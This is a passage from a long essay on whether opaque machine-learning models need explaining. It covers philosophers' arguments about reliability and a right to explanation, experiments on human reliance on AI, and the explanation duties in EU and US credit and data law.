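Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a more general theory called *computational reliabilism*. It holds that people are justified in believing a model's outputs if they come from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a model calculates doses of chemotherapy. A doctor needn't know how it arrives at a dose, but does need evidence that its past success wasn't luck. Durán and Jongsma borrow four kinds of evidence from earlier work on computer simulations:

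- verification and validation, which compare the results with known solutions and with experiments
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of one particular model
- a history of successes and failures with the methods used to build and run such systems
- the judgement of experts in the field

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations alone could justify trust in a model. They ask why anyone should trust a second program used to explain the dose model. This is a good objection to explanations that nobody can check, but not to counterfactuals or to models simple enough to read.

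On this theory, a model needs more than a good test score to count as reliable, because expert judgement also matters. Buijsman gives the example of a model that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a test set, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

This makes the theory more plausible, but it also brings back some of the need for explanation. Experts can reject the face model without examining how it works because its only input is a face. If a model receives a patient's entire medical record, they can't judge whether it relies on sensible evidence until someone finds out which parts of the record it uses. Durán and Jongsma themselves suggest adding transparency to the list of evidence, as a contribution to reliability rather than a substitute for it.

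They also deny that a justified belief is enough to justify an action. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can accept the prediction and still disagree about which risk is worse. They need to discuss the treatments with each other and with the parents, but they may not need to know how the model works.

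### Getting the benefits of explanation in other ways

Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people usually want interpretability as a means to some other end, which they can often achieve without interpreting the model. Buijsman summarises her replies to three reasons for demanding explanations.

One reason for wanting an explanation is that people need a justification for relying on a model. Krishnan replies, much like Durán and Jongsma, that the model's reliability can provide that justification.

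Another reason to want explanations is that they might reveal discrimination. Krishnan replies that statistics on a model's decisions can reveal bias, and that developers can correct it without an explanation. There is good evidence that this can work. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out that in 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues found bias in an unexplainable healthcare algorithm. But statistics only reveal differences between groups that somebody thought to compare, and a fair average can hide an unfair decision about one person.

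Finally, people may need explanations when they disagree with a model. Krishnan suggests that it is enough to know which features the model used. This seems right for some disagreements. If the loan applicant starts a better-paid job next week, the officer knows that the bank's network didn't account for this, because the new job isn't among its four inputs. But knowing the inputs doesn't help when the officer relies on the same facts the network used and weighs them differently. Similarly, a radiologist who disagrees with a network about a scan learns almost nothing from knowing that it used every pixel.

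### Are human experts any less opaque?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that critics of opaque models apply a double standard, often taking for granted that people can explain their own decisions. A human credit checker may favour a well-dressed applicant over an unshaven one without realising it, then give a respectable financial reason. In experiments by Johansson and colleagues, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and they sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

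Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation and don't conclude that accuracy is enough. They think the right should require the kind of reasons people give each other, such as "your debts are too high", rather than an account of a model's inner workings. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, attributes a stronger argument to them and rejects it. On his reading, they argue that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders, so it is a mistake to want it to be more transparent. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. We might want more transparency from people too, or we might ask more of machines because transparency is easier to get from them.

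Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that it often is easier. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8 that crashed, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle, so the flight software pushed the nose down. In ordinary terms, the software "believed" that the plane was climbing too steeply. But to prevent another crash, engineers had to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Engineers can inspect and change software much more easily than a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh think this also makes the engineers more responsible for it.

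The example supports access to a system's design, but it is less useful as an argument about neural networks. Engineers wrote the rules of the flight software, so there was a readable design to examine. The bank's network has no such design. Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument is about cases like this. An image network might depend on a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the colour value of a pixel. Nobody knows how to express this as a belief about dogs. They conclude that for such networks the reasons Zerilli and colleagues ask for may not exist. A post-hoc method could still supply a plausible reason, but Savulescu, Babic and Cohen argue that such methods provide at most reasons that would justify an output, not the reasons that produced it.

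The philosopher Uwe Peters points to another difference between human and machine explanations. When people give a reason, they commit themselves to acting on it later, and others criticise them if they don't. Suppose a loan officer says he refused an applicant because two years in a job is too short. If he approves a similar applicant the next day, his colleagues will ask why. In follow-ups to the photograph experiment, people who had defended the wrong face tended to pick that face when asked to choose again. So a reason that was false when someone gave it can become true of their later decisions. A program that explains the bank's network has no such effect, because its explanations don't change the network.

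This difference is real, but it doesn't always favour people. The network at least gives identical applicants identical scores, and an officer who commits to a bad reason may apply it for years.

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, suggests comparing opaque models with specialists instead of ordinary people. Patients reasonably rely on doctors whose reasoning they couldn't follow without years of training, but another doctor can usually follow it and object. Ross acknowledges that perhaps no one understands what each piece of data contributes in a very complex model. The comparison therefore works best when outsiders can check the model's results as thoroughly as doctors check each other's reasoning.

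### An accurate adviser and a worse decision

The outcome view assumes that a more accurate model leads to better decisions. Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that outcomes are what matter, but replies that in high-stakes settings a doctor or an official usually makes the final decision. The outcome therefore also depends on whether that person follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

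People can rely too little on a model. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw the answer from a system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their own. They were right 55.5% of the time before seeing the system's answer and 53.9% afterwards. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

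These figures are hard to reconcile if the system was also right about 86% of the reviews in the experiment. If its mistakes were also unrelated to the participants' mistakes, it would have been right in about 83% of disagreements. Participants who accepted the system's answer in a random 28% of disagreements would then have improved to about 64% accuracy. Since they got slightly worse, they must have accepted its answer mostly when it was wrong, or it must have been less than 86% accurate on these reviews. The second explanation seems likelier, and it would make the experiment weaker evidence that people fail to use good advice.

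Yin and colleagues (2019) found more direct evidence that people respond weakly to information about a model's accuracy. Participants who were told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those told that it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time. Experience made a somewhat larger difference. After participants saw that the model had been right 55% of the time, their agreement settled at around 75%, compared with 85–90% when it had always been right.

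People can also rely on a model too much. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse overall than those whose system was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests they had stopped checking. More experienced recruiters did better than others with the weaker system but worse with the stronger one, apparently because they were more inclined to trust their own judgement.

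In a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, the effect of AI depended on the task. GPT-4, then a leading language model, improved their performance by 40% at inventing products. On a business problem where it missed relevant information, consultants who used it did 23% worse than those who didn't. A short course in using GPT-4 didn't help, as those who took it did 29% worse and those who used GPT-4 without it did 16% worse. Newer models might solve that problem easily, but they will have other weaknesses, and users who don't know what these are could make the same mistake.

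These experiments show that a better model doesn't always lead to better decisions. They don't yet show that explanations would solve this problem. Dell'Acqua's recruiters stayed alert because their system was worse, not because anyone explained it to them.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

The most common kinds of explanation mostly don't improve people's decisions. Buijsman cites four studies, including one about prescribing, in which people saw a model's output along with either scores for each feature's importance or counterfactuals. Their decisions improved little or not at all. In some of these studies, people were also no better at predicting the model's output for new inputs.

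Buijsman takes this to mean that the explanations failed to make the models less opaque, so the studies provide little evidence about what would happen if people did understand a model. That is a fair reading, but it leaves little support for the claim that understanding improves decisions. A hospital has to choose among the explanations that exist. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together, but the experiments give little reason to expect this from feature scores and counterfactuals.

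Explanations do sometimes keep people from relying too much on a system. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025) designed task-specific explanations that made the system's answers easier to check. People then followed wrong advice less often and did better overall. Spatola (2024) had people solve reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations. Those who saw no explanations relied on the chatbot more, and continued to do so after its accuracy dropped.

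The explanations that worked seem to have helped people check the answer, and they didn't have to describe how the system found it. If a program's answer is that a maze has a way out, a line drawn along the route lets anyone confirm this in seconds, however the program found it. For the same reason, a chatbot's explanation of a puzzle can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe the chatbot's own calculations.

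With loans, however, no explanation lets an officer confirm that an applicant would have defaulted. The officer can check whether the bank has the applicant's debt right and whether high debt is a sensible reason to refuse a loan, but must wait to find out whether the prediction was correct. Explanations are therefore least able to improve decisions when the right answer is hard to verify, which is also when people most need help deciding whether to trust a model.

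Buijsman adds that explanations could improve future outcomes by helping developers correct mistakes. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, and it was easy to guess why. Less obvious mistakes are harder to diagnose without an explanation. But Buijsman admits this may be partly wishful thinking, because developers often can't do much about a known flaw except retrain the model, and retraining wasn't enough to fix KataGo.

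### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument for looking inside an accurate model comes from a 2015 pneumonia study by Rich Caruana and colleagues. A model that predicted which patients would die assigned a lower risk to those with asthma. The pattern in the records was real because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. Using the model to decide who needed treatment could therefore have been deadly. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate but transparent model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma.

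Some invented figures show why an accuracy test would miss the danger.

| Patients | Usual treatment | Deaths with usual treatment | Deaths if sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive care | 5% | 20% |
| Without asthma | Ordinary ward | 10% | 12% |

A model trained on this hospital's records would correctly predict a lower death rate for patients with asthma. It would be just as accurate on records kept out of training, because those patients also had the usual treatment. But if the hospital started sending home the patients with the lowest predicted risk, deaths per 1,000 patients with asthma would rise from 50 to 200.

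London replies that the model correctly predicts who is likely to die under current practice, and that the mistake is to use it to decide who needs treatment. He also warns that a readable model can encourage this mistake, because people tend to interpret its weights as causes. His solution is to state exactly what a model is for and to test it for that use.

London is right about the mistake, but a proper test here would mean sending patients home and counting deaths. Reading the model revealed the problem before anyone was hurt. But doctors recognised it only because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If the misleading pattern had involved an obscure blood test, they might not have noticed it. Finding the problem didn't strictly require a transparent model either, since someone who suspected it could have run an opaque network twice on each patient, with and without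 asthma, and seen that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

The case fits Grote's view in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medicine is a problem insofar as it threatens two aims: models that still work in new circumstances, and good joint decisions by doctors and machines. New circumstances include a change in treatment or a different hospital. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

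### Evidence that can justify an opaque model

Researchers can test the whole arrangement in which a model is used, instead of the model alone. In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each screening mammogram. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) tried replacing one of them with an AI system. The radiologist and the system assessed each mammogram independently, and a woman went for further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. Buijsman reports that this saved a lot of work and found a larger share of the cancers.

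This result is much better evidence than an accuracy score, and it doesn't depend on explaining the system. But it applies only to the arrangement tested, because radiologists who saw the system's output first might have become as careless as Dell'Acqua's recruiters. Finding more cancers also doesn't necessarily mean that patients live longer, which is what they want, because some of the cancers that screening finds would never have harmed them.

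Independent checks can also come from other methods. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder 2026) discusses astronomers who combine radio telescopes around the world to make pictures of black holes. Their data are so sparse that many different pictures would fit them. The paper argues that the astronomers may use opaque machine learning, but should trust it only where other methods provide independent checks. Where such checks exist, there is little need to make the machine learning explainable.

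The bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records can't show how often its refusals are mistaken. To find out, it could lend to 500 applicants with scores near 0.81, whom it would normally refuse. If the network's scores are accurate, about 405 of them will repay, give or take 9. Because a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns, the bank should expect a net loss equal to its earnings from 450 repaid loans. A hospital may also never learn whether a model was wrong to classify a mole as harmless, because a pathologist may never examine the mole under a microscope.

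Somebody also has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* assigns this to public regulators, and argues that unexplained medical AI can be acceptable if it passes rigorous performance tests. It makes this claim for "at least lower risk" tools, which is more cautious than claiming that high stakes favour accuracy. Buijsman concedes that outcomes give no reason to reject an opaque system if it really does lead to better results despite the problems of reliance and correction. Any remaining objection has to be about how institutions treat people.

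### Giving the model a different job

Buijsman proposes changing what the model does. If its output is nearly the same as the final decision, the person in charge can only accept or reject it, and will struggle to explain the result. The model can instead help at an earlier stage, or make only the decisions that nobody needs to contest.

Zhang and colleagues built a system of the first type for sepsis. It suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them, rather than telling doctors whether a patient has sepsis. The doctors then base their diagnosis on the test results, which they understand and can explain. Buijsman's example of the second type comes from a health insurer, where a model scores each claim. The insurer automatically pays claims with high scores, and an employee assesses the others without AI, so a person can give reasons for every rejection.

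The bank could copy the insurer. Applicants who score 0.90 or more would get their loans at once. The applicant who scored 0.81 would go to a loan officer, who would decide without seeing her score and explain any refusal. The bank would keep much of the network's speed, and the officer couldn't simply defer to the network. But officers might judge these borderline cases less accurately than the network does.

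The proposal makes each refusal explainable, but the network still influences who gets refused. Suppose 5,000 women and 5,000 equally creditworthy men apply. The network approves 6,000 people and sends 2,400 women and 1,600 men to the officers, who treat both sexes alike and refuse 70% of each group. The bank therefore refuses 1,680 women and 1,120 men, or about 34% of the women and 22% of the men. The officers give honest reasons for every refusal, and they never mention the network. The bank would discover the problem only by comparing the network's automatic approvals of women and men, as Krishnan recommends.

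Something similar can happen with the sepsis system. A doctor can explain a diagnosis using the tests the patient had, but not using a test the system never suggested. Buijsman assumes that doctors will remain able to choose tests themselves. A hospital could check this by having doctors plan tests for some patients before seeing the system's suggestions.

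## Whether people are owed an explanation of decisions about them

Even if trials showed that the bank's network makes better lending decisions than its officers or any simple model, the loan applicant could still object that the bank refused her without being able to tell her why. Better accuracy wouldn't answer this objection, which is about how the bank treats her.

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a scoring model, to help decide which teachers to fire. The model was complex and secret, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Their colleague Sarah Bax asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it couldn't explain. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a right to explanations in cases like this.

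### An argument from self-advocacy

The argument treats rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. Its steps are roughly these:

1. People have a right to a protection if it guards an important and widespread interest that is under threat, works better than the alternatives, and has a tolerable cost.
2. In institutions they can't avoid, people have an important interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which means being able to speak up for themselves and plan around the rules.
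3. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
5. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
6. Therefore, people in such institutions have a right to explanations.

Informed self-advocacy includes having a say in an institution's rules, adjusting to them, and getting mistakes corrected. A loan applicant might comment on a proposed lending rule, pay off some debt before applying again, or show that a clerk mistyped her debt. These abilities depend on each other. She has little reason to spend two years paying off debt if the bank might then refuse her because of an error that nobody will fix.

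The interest in an explanation is weaker where people can leave. A member who dislikes a chess club's rules can join another club, but nobody can opt out of the courts. Vredenburgh also counts private institutions as unavoidable if they distribute goods that people need for a fair chance in life. Credit is one such good in a society where poorer people have to borrow to pay for their education.

Vredenburgh argues that self-advocacy matters so much in these institutions because punishment is legitimate only if people had a chance to follow the rules, and competition for scarce goods is fair only if everyone can learn the rules about equally well. The argument applies to human bureaucracies as much as to algorithms. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, for example, the state arrests and executes Josef K. without ever telling him the charge.

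The claim that people need explanations, not just evidence that something is wrong, is harder to defend. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. Nobody explained the rejections to him, but the test result was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint.

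Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. Suppose a woman learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score. She may not know that the employer treats credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that there is little evidence for this. Unless she knows why the employer uses the score, she can't see what is wrong with using it.

### What the explanation should contain

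Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it. A bank could say that it lends only to people with at least a 90% chance of repaying, because a default costs it nine times what it earns from a repaid loan. A causal explanation describes what generally produces the result the rule rewards, such as habits that help people repay their debts.

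Causal explanations in this sense are about borrowers in general, whereas counterfactual explanations are about the bank's network. If the network gave higher scores to owners of a certain phone, a counterfactual explanation might lead the applicant to buy one. A causal explanation wouldn't, because the phone doesn't help anyone repay a loan. Causal explanations therefore discourage people from raising their scores without becoming safer borrowers, but an applicant who followed the advice and did become safer might still be refused the loan because she has the wrong phone.

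A short, general explanation may not help the person who receives it, but a detailed one for each person could be too expensive. Vredenburgh argues that institutions should describe their rules in general terms and give people free access to experts who can help them use the information, as a caseworker helps someone claim benefits. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could.

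A general description of an algorithm is sometimes enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government used an algorithm to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. It divided each person's yearly income evenly among the fortnights of the year. If someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the algorithm would calculate her income as $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and the government might demand her benefits back. Anyone who knew the method could see the error without examining her case in detail.

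The bank's network is harder to describe. Vredenburgh considers explanations of algorithms "both possible and cheap", partly because a computer can fit a simpler model to a complex one and check how often the two agree. But a simpler model can agree with the network about most applicants and still give the wrong reason for refusing a particular applicant. The claim that explanations are "cheap" therefore looks too optimistic for opaque models.

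Vredenburgh has a fallback for processes that nobody can describe accurately in simple terms, which depends on the stakes:

- If little is at stake, there is no right to an explanation.
- If a lot is at stake and the institution distributes harms or things people are entitled to, it may not use a process so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to meet its rules.
- If a lot is at stake but the institution distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation can be enough, as long as it leaves competitors equally well informed.

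Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement, so the bank might have to give up its network even if the network were more accurate. Accuracy still matters, because giving up an accurate model harms other people, such as safe borrowers whom a cruder model would refuse. For loans this harm is probably small, since interpretable models are often about as accurate as networks on such data. Giving up a network that finds cancers in scans could do much more harm.

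### Showing that power is legitimate

Lazar reaches a similar conclusion in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* by starting from power. Someone has power over other people if they can shape those people's prospects, options or beliefs, but those people can't do the same to them. Computer systems let a few people exercise more power over more lives. For example, the company behind COMPAS could affect decisions about defendants in dozens of places by changing how its software defines fairness.

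Lazar argues that people who use power for good ends must also follow proper procedures and be authorised by those they have power over. Citizens can't hold anyone to these conditions if they can't tell whether the conditions are met. Lazar therefore adds a *publicity requirement*, according to which a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether someone is using power legitimately and with authority.

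Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes a case of government decisions made without publicity. In March 2025, the US State Department began using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. Within a month and a half, there were reports of 1,400 revoked visas. The students didn't see the evidence against them, and the government didn't explain how it used the AI, so the public couldn't have known whether the decisions were correct.

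Lazar goes further and argues that secret authority isn't authority at all. In Lazar's example, a town picks 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies each privately and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up someone else's litter but can't prove that she is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority over you. One could reply that she has authority and merely can't prove it, like a driver who has left her licence at home. But the publicity requirement doesn't depend on this example, because citizens need to know what the powerful are doing to hold them to account.

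On Lazar's view, institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the people they make decisions about. They don't have to explain every decision, but they must be able to explain how they make decisions. This includes the rules they apply, the data they trained the model on, whether they treat similar people alike, whether a tiny change in the input would reverse a result, and who approved the system. An institution could document most of this without knowing what any neuron in the model does. Lazar also asks institutions to show that they base decisions on the right reasons, which would be harder with an opaque model.

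Lazar considers the objection that a patient would prefer an unexplained treatment that works to an explained one that works less well. He replies that the same reasoning would justify a wise dictator. Medicine is also a special case, because researchers can verify results in trials, and doctors usually want what their patients want. The bank doesn't fully meet either condition. It doesn't find out whether the people it refuses would have repaid, and it wants to make profitable loans, while the applicant wants her loan approved.

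The argument is nevertheless stronger against a court than against a bank, because a court acts in the public's name, while a private company usually acts only with the public's permission. Lazar allows that the full procedural standards may not apply to private companies. The applicant has a better case with Vredenburgh's argument, which covers private lenders directly.

### Whether the right asks for too much

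Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases there is no such right. They consider rights to explanations of single decisions, to explanations of whole systems, and to explanations based on public reason, the idea that states should justify their power with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. They argue that each of these rights is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science.

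The loan applicant's case gives some support to each objection. If she could have an officer reconsider her application from scratch, she might not need an explanation of the network. If she wanted to know exactly why she scored 0.81, nobody could tell her. If she suspected discrimination, statistics on the bank's decisions would be better evidence than a letter explaining the decision about her.

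Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right to one. Whether they are too rare also depends on how much explanations cost. Suppose the bank refuses 4,000 people a year, and one refusal in 200 results from an error that only an explanation would reveal. That is 20 people, and nobody knows in advance who they are, so the bank can help them only by offering explanations to all 4,000. It might well be worth sending an automatic letter listing the facts used in each decision, but it probably wouldn't be worth paying experts to trace the network's calculations 4,000 times.

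Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can give the explanations people want. Suppose a bank denies someone a mortgage because they have never had a long-term loan. The applicant may want to know why this matters. Perhaps people with experience of credit use it more responsibly, or perhaps having had a long-term loan is just a sign of wealth, which would be a less fair basis for the decision. To judge whether the decision was fair, the applicant needs to know both that the bank considered loan history and why it did.

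Taylor sees three problems with giving people a right to an explanation of decisions about them. It may be impossible to find out which factors made a difference in a complex system. The system also has no reasons to give. Finally, institutions would have to reveal far more about their decisions than anyone ever demanded of bank managers.

Finding the factors behind a decision is easier for loans than for many other decisions, because the bank can change the applicant's loan history and run the network again to see whether the decision changes. The absence of reasons is a deeper problem, but people at the bank chose the features, the training records and the pass mark, and they can give reasons for those choices. They can also check whether loan history still predicts repayment among people who are equally wealthy. The burden of explaining would not be entirely new, since American lenders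 already have to give reasons for refusing credit, although the reasons can be very brief.

Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object without knowing why. Judging outcomes would protect groups from many injustices, but it wouldn't tell the mortgage applicant what to do before applying again. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well it would protect people's autonomy.

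### Robbins's catch-22

Robbins has a different objection to requiring explanations, which he calls a catch-22. People want to know a model's reasons so that they can check whether those reasons are acceptable, which requires knowing what the acceptable reasons are. But Robbins argues that anyone who knows that could write the rules by hand and wouldn't need machine learning.

The argument overlooks the difference between knowing which considerations are acceptable and knowing how much each should count. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give the example of a law school that considers only college grades and an entrance test. If one candidate has a grade average of 3.9 and a test score of 155, and another has 3.4 and 168, the first is ahead by half a grade point and the second by 13 test points. The school should therefore prefer the first only if a full grade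 point is worth more than 26 test points. The admissions staff may not know whether it is, but a computer could estimate this from the records of past students.

People can also recognise a bad reason without a complete list of good ones. A loan officer who discovered that the network gave lower scores to people with foreign-sounding names would know something was wrong, even if she couldn't write a lending formula. The doctors who spotted the misleading effect of asthma in the pneumonia model didn't need a complete theory of who survives pneumonia either.

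Robbins's argument does work against some opaque models. If the bank has a short list of acceptable features, a computer can find the weights for a points table or an additive model, so the bank may not need a network. This approach doesn't work for scans, because nobody can list all the pixel patterns that indicate disease. But a doctor who learned that a network relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the image would still know that was a bad reason.

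### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives good reasons for it. Babic and colleagues imagine a man who donates blood to find out whether he has an infection. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk. They also imagine a public formula for allocating organs that is simple enough for everyone to understand. It is fair except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car, so people who understand it will trust it less.

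Babic and colleagues conclude that people need a right to a justification, not to an explanation. They compare this with a court appeal, where the judge assesses the trial judge's stated reasons and doesn't try to discover the trial judge's real motives. If a patient wants to know why he is low on the kidney waiting list, the hospital should discuss how urgently patients need a transplant, how likely it is to succeed, and whether the order of the list is fair.

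But an institution can give a good reason for a decision that it made unfairly. A bank that secretly required women to earn more than men, as in the earlier example, could tell a woman that her income is too low. This sounds reasonable, because a cautious bank might require the same income from everyone. She would have to know how the bank treats men to see the injustice. Babic and colleagues would also examine the bank's decisions as a whole, which should reveal the problem, but this requires finding out what the bank actually does. Lazar also thinks justification alone isn't enough, because it doesn't show how an institution reached its decision or whether it had the authority to make it.

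What the loan applicant needs in order to contest a refusal depends on what went wrong.

| Possible fault | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A clerk typed the wrong debt | The facts the bank used about her |
| The bank's rule relies on something irrelevant | The rule, and the bank's reason for it |
| The bank applies different rules to men and women | A comparison of many applicants |
| The facts and the rule are fine, but she would in fact have repaid | Perhaps nothing, unless another bank lends to her |

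She therefore first needs an explanation of which facts and rule the bank used, and then a justification of the rule. A justification alone wouldn't reveal the typing error, because refusing people with large debts may be a good policy.

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have changed the decision, which helps her comply with the rule more than it helps her contest it. Pamuk imagines a child-protection agency whose algorithm tells parents what they must change to get their child back. They might have to move house or start mental health treatment without learning why this would make the child safer. The explanation gives the parents a way to get their child back, but it also gives the state more control over their lives. Pamuk would rather have governments justify the whole system to the public in terms people can understand.

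In *Explanation < Justification*, Gillis and Simons (2019) also emphasise the system as a whole. They consider an institution accountable only if it must justify its choices to someone who can penalise it for an inadequate justification. Those choices include the model's purpose and how the institution built it. Gillis and Simons want regulators as well as individuals to receive these justifications, because individuals rarely have the information or expertise to judge them. The loan applicant can check her own debt, but a regulator is better placed to ask why the bank set its pass mark at 0.90.

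### What European law requires

Several laws already give people something like a right to an explanation, and they link it to the stakes in different ways.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What people can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and usually a human review and a chance to contest the decision |
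| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, have legal or similarly significant effects and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit, whether a person or a computer decides | The specific main reasons |

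Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids fully automated decisions of this kind unless a contract requires them, a law allows them or the person explicitly agrees. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that Article 22 can apply even when an agency only calculates a score and leaves the decision to the lender. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

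Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the question in February 2025. The case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. She asked how the agency had reached its result, and the dispute reached the court as case C-203/22.

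The court decided that she was entitled to an explanation. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. The agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

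Under this ruling, the bank might satisfy the loan applicant by explaining which of her data it used and how a smaller debt would have changed her score, but sending her the network's 10,701 parameters wouldn't be enough. The ruling is mainly about how the agency reached its result, so it may not require the bank to defend its choice of rule.

The agency also couldn't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025* notes that the court provided for closed proceedings in such cases. A company that makes this claim has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

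Article 86 of the AI Act would help people whom the GDPR may leave out. If a loan officer makes the final decision after seeing the network's score, the bank could argue that the decision isn't fully automated. Article 86 can still apply, because it also covers decisions people make with the help of a high-risk system. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud.

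The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed them. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, which applies to uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of these duties, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But it depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, which seem to be among those postponed, so loan applicants probably can't count on it before December 2027.

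At the other end of the scale, the European Commission gives video games as an example of minimal-risk AI, a category that presumably includes programs that play Go. The Act doesn't require anyone to explain a move in a game, but legal duties depend on how people use a system. If a website used a network to ban suspected cheats, a professional player who lost her income could argue that the ban affected her significantly, and ask for an explanation under the GDPR.

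### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders that refuse credit have to give the applicant their main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Vredenburgh contrasts this duty with US discrimination law, under which employers have to justify a hiring practice only when there is evidence of unfairness. She suggests that the difference makes sense because more depends on one credit decision than on one job application. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually used, and suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can simply give "length of residence" as a reason, though this is far from a justification.

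Even with a points table, the main reason may not be obvious, because the official interpretation allows a lender to compare the applicant's points with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. The averages below are invented.

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | 32 |
| Time in current job | 8 | 14 | 9 |
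| Debt | −12 | −14 | −16 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −4 | −3 |
| Total | 16 | 36 | 22 |

She loses the most points on income (10) when compared with all applicants, but on missed payments (7) when compared with those who just passed. The bank could truthfully name either as the main reason, though the comparison with people who just passed is more useful to someone who wants to know how to pass. A network has no points to compare, so the bank has to rely on a method such as SHAP, whose results also depend on the comparison group and may misrepresent how the network works.

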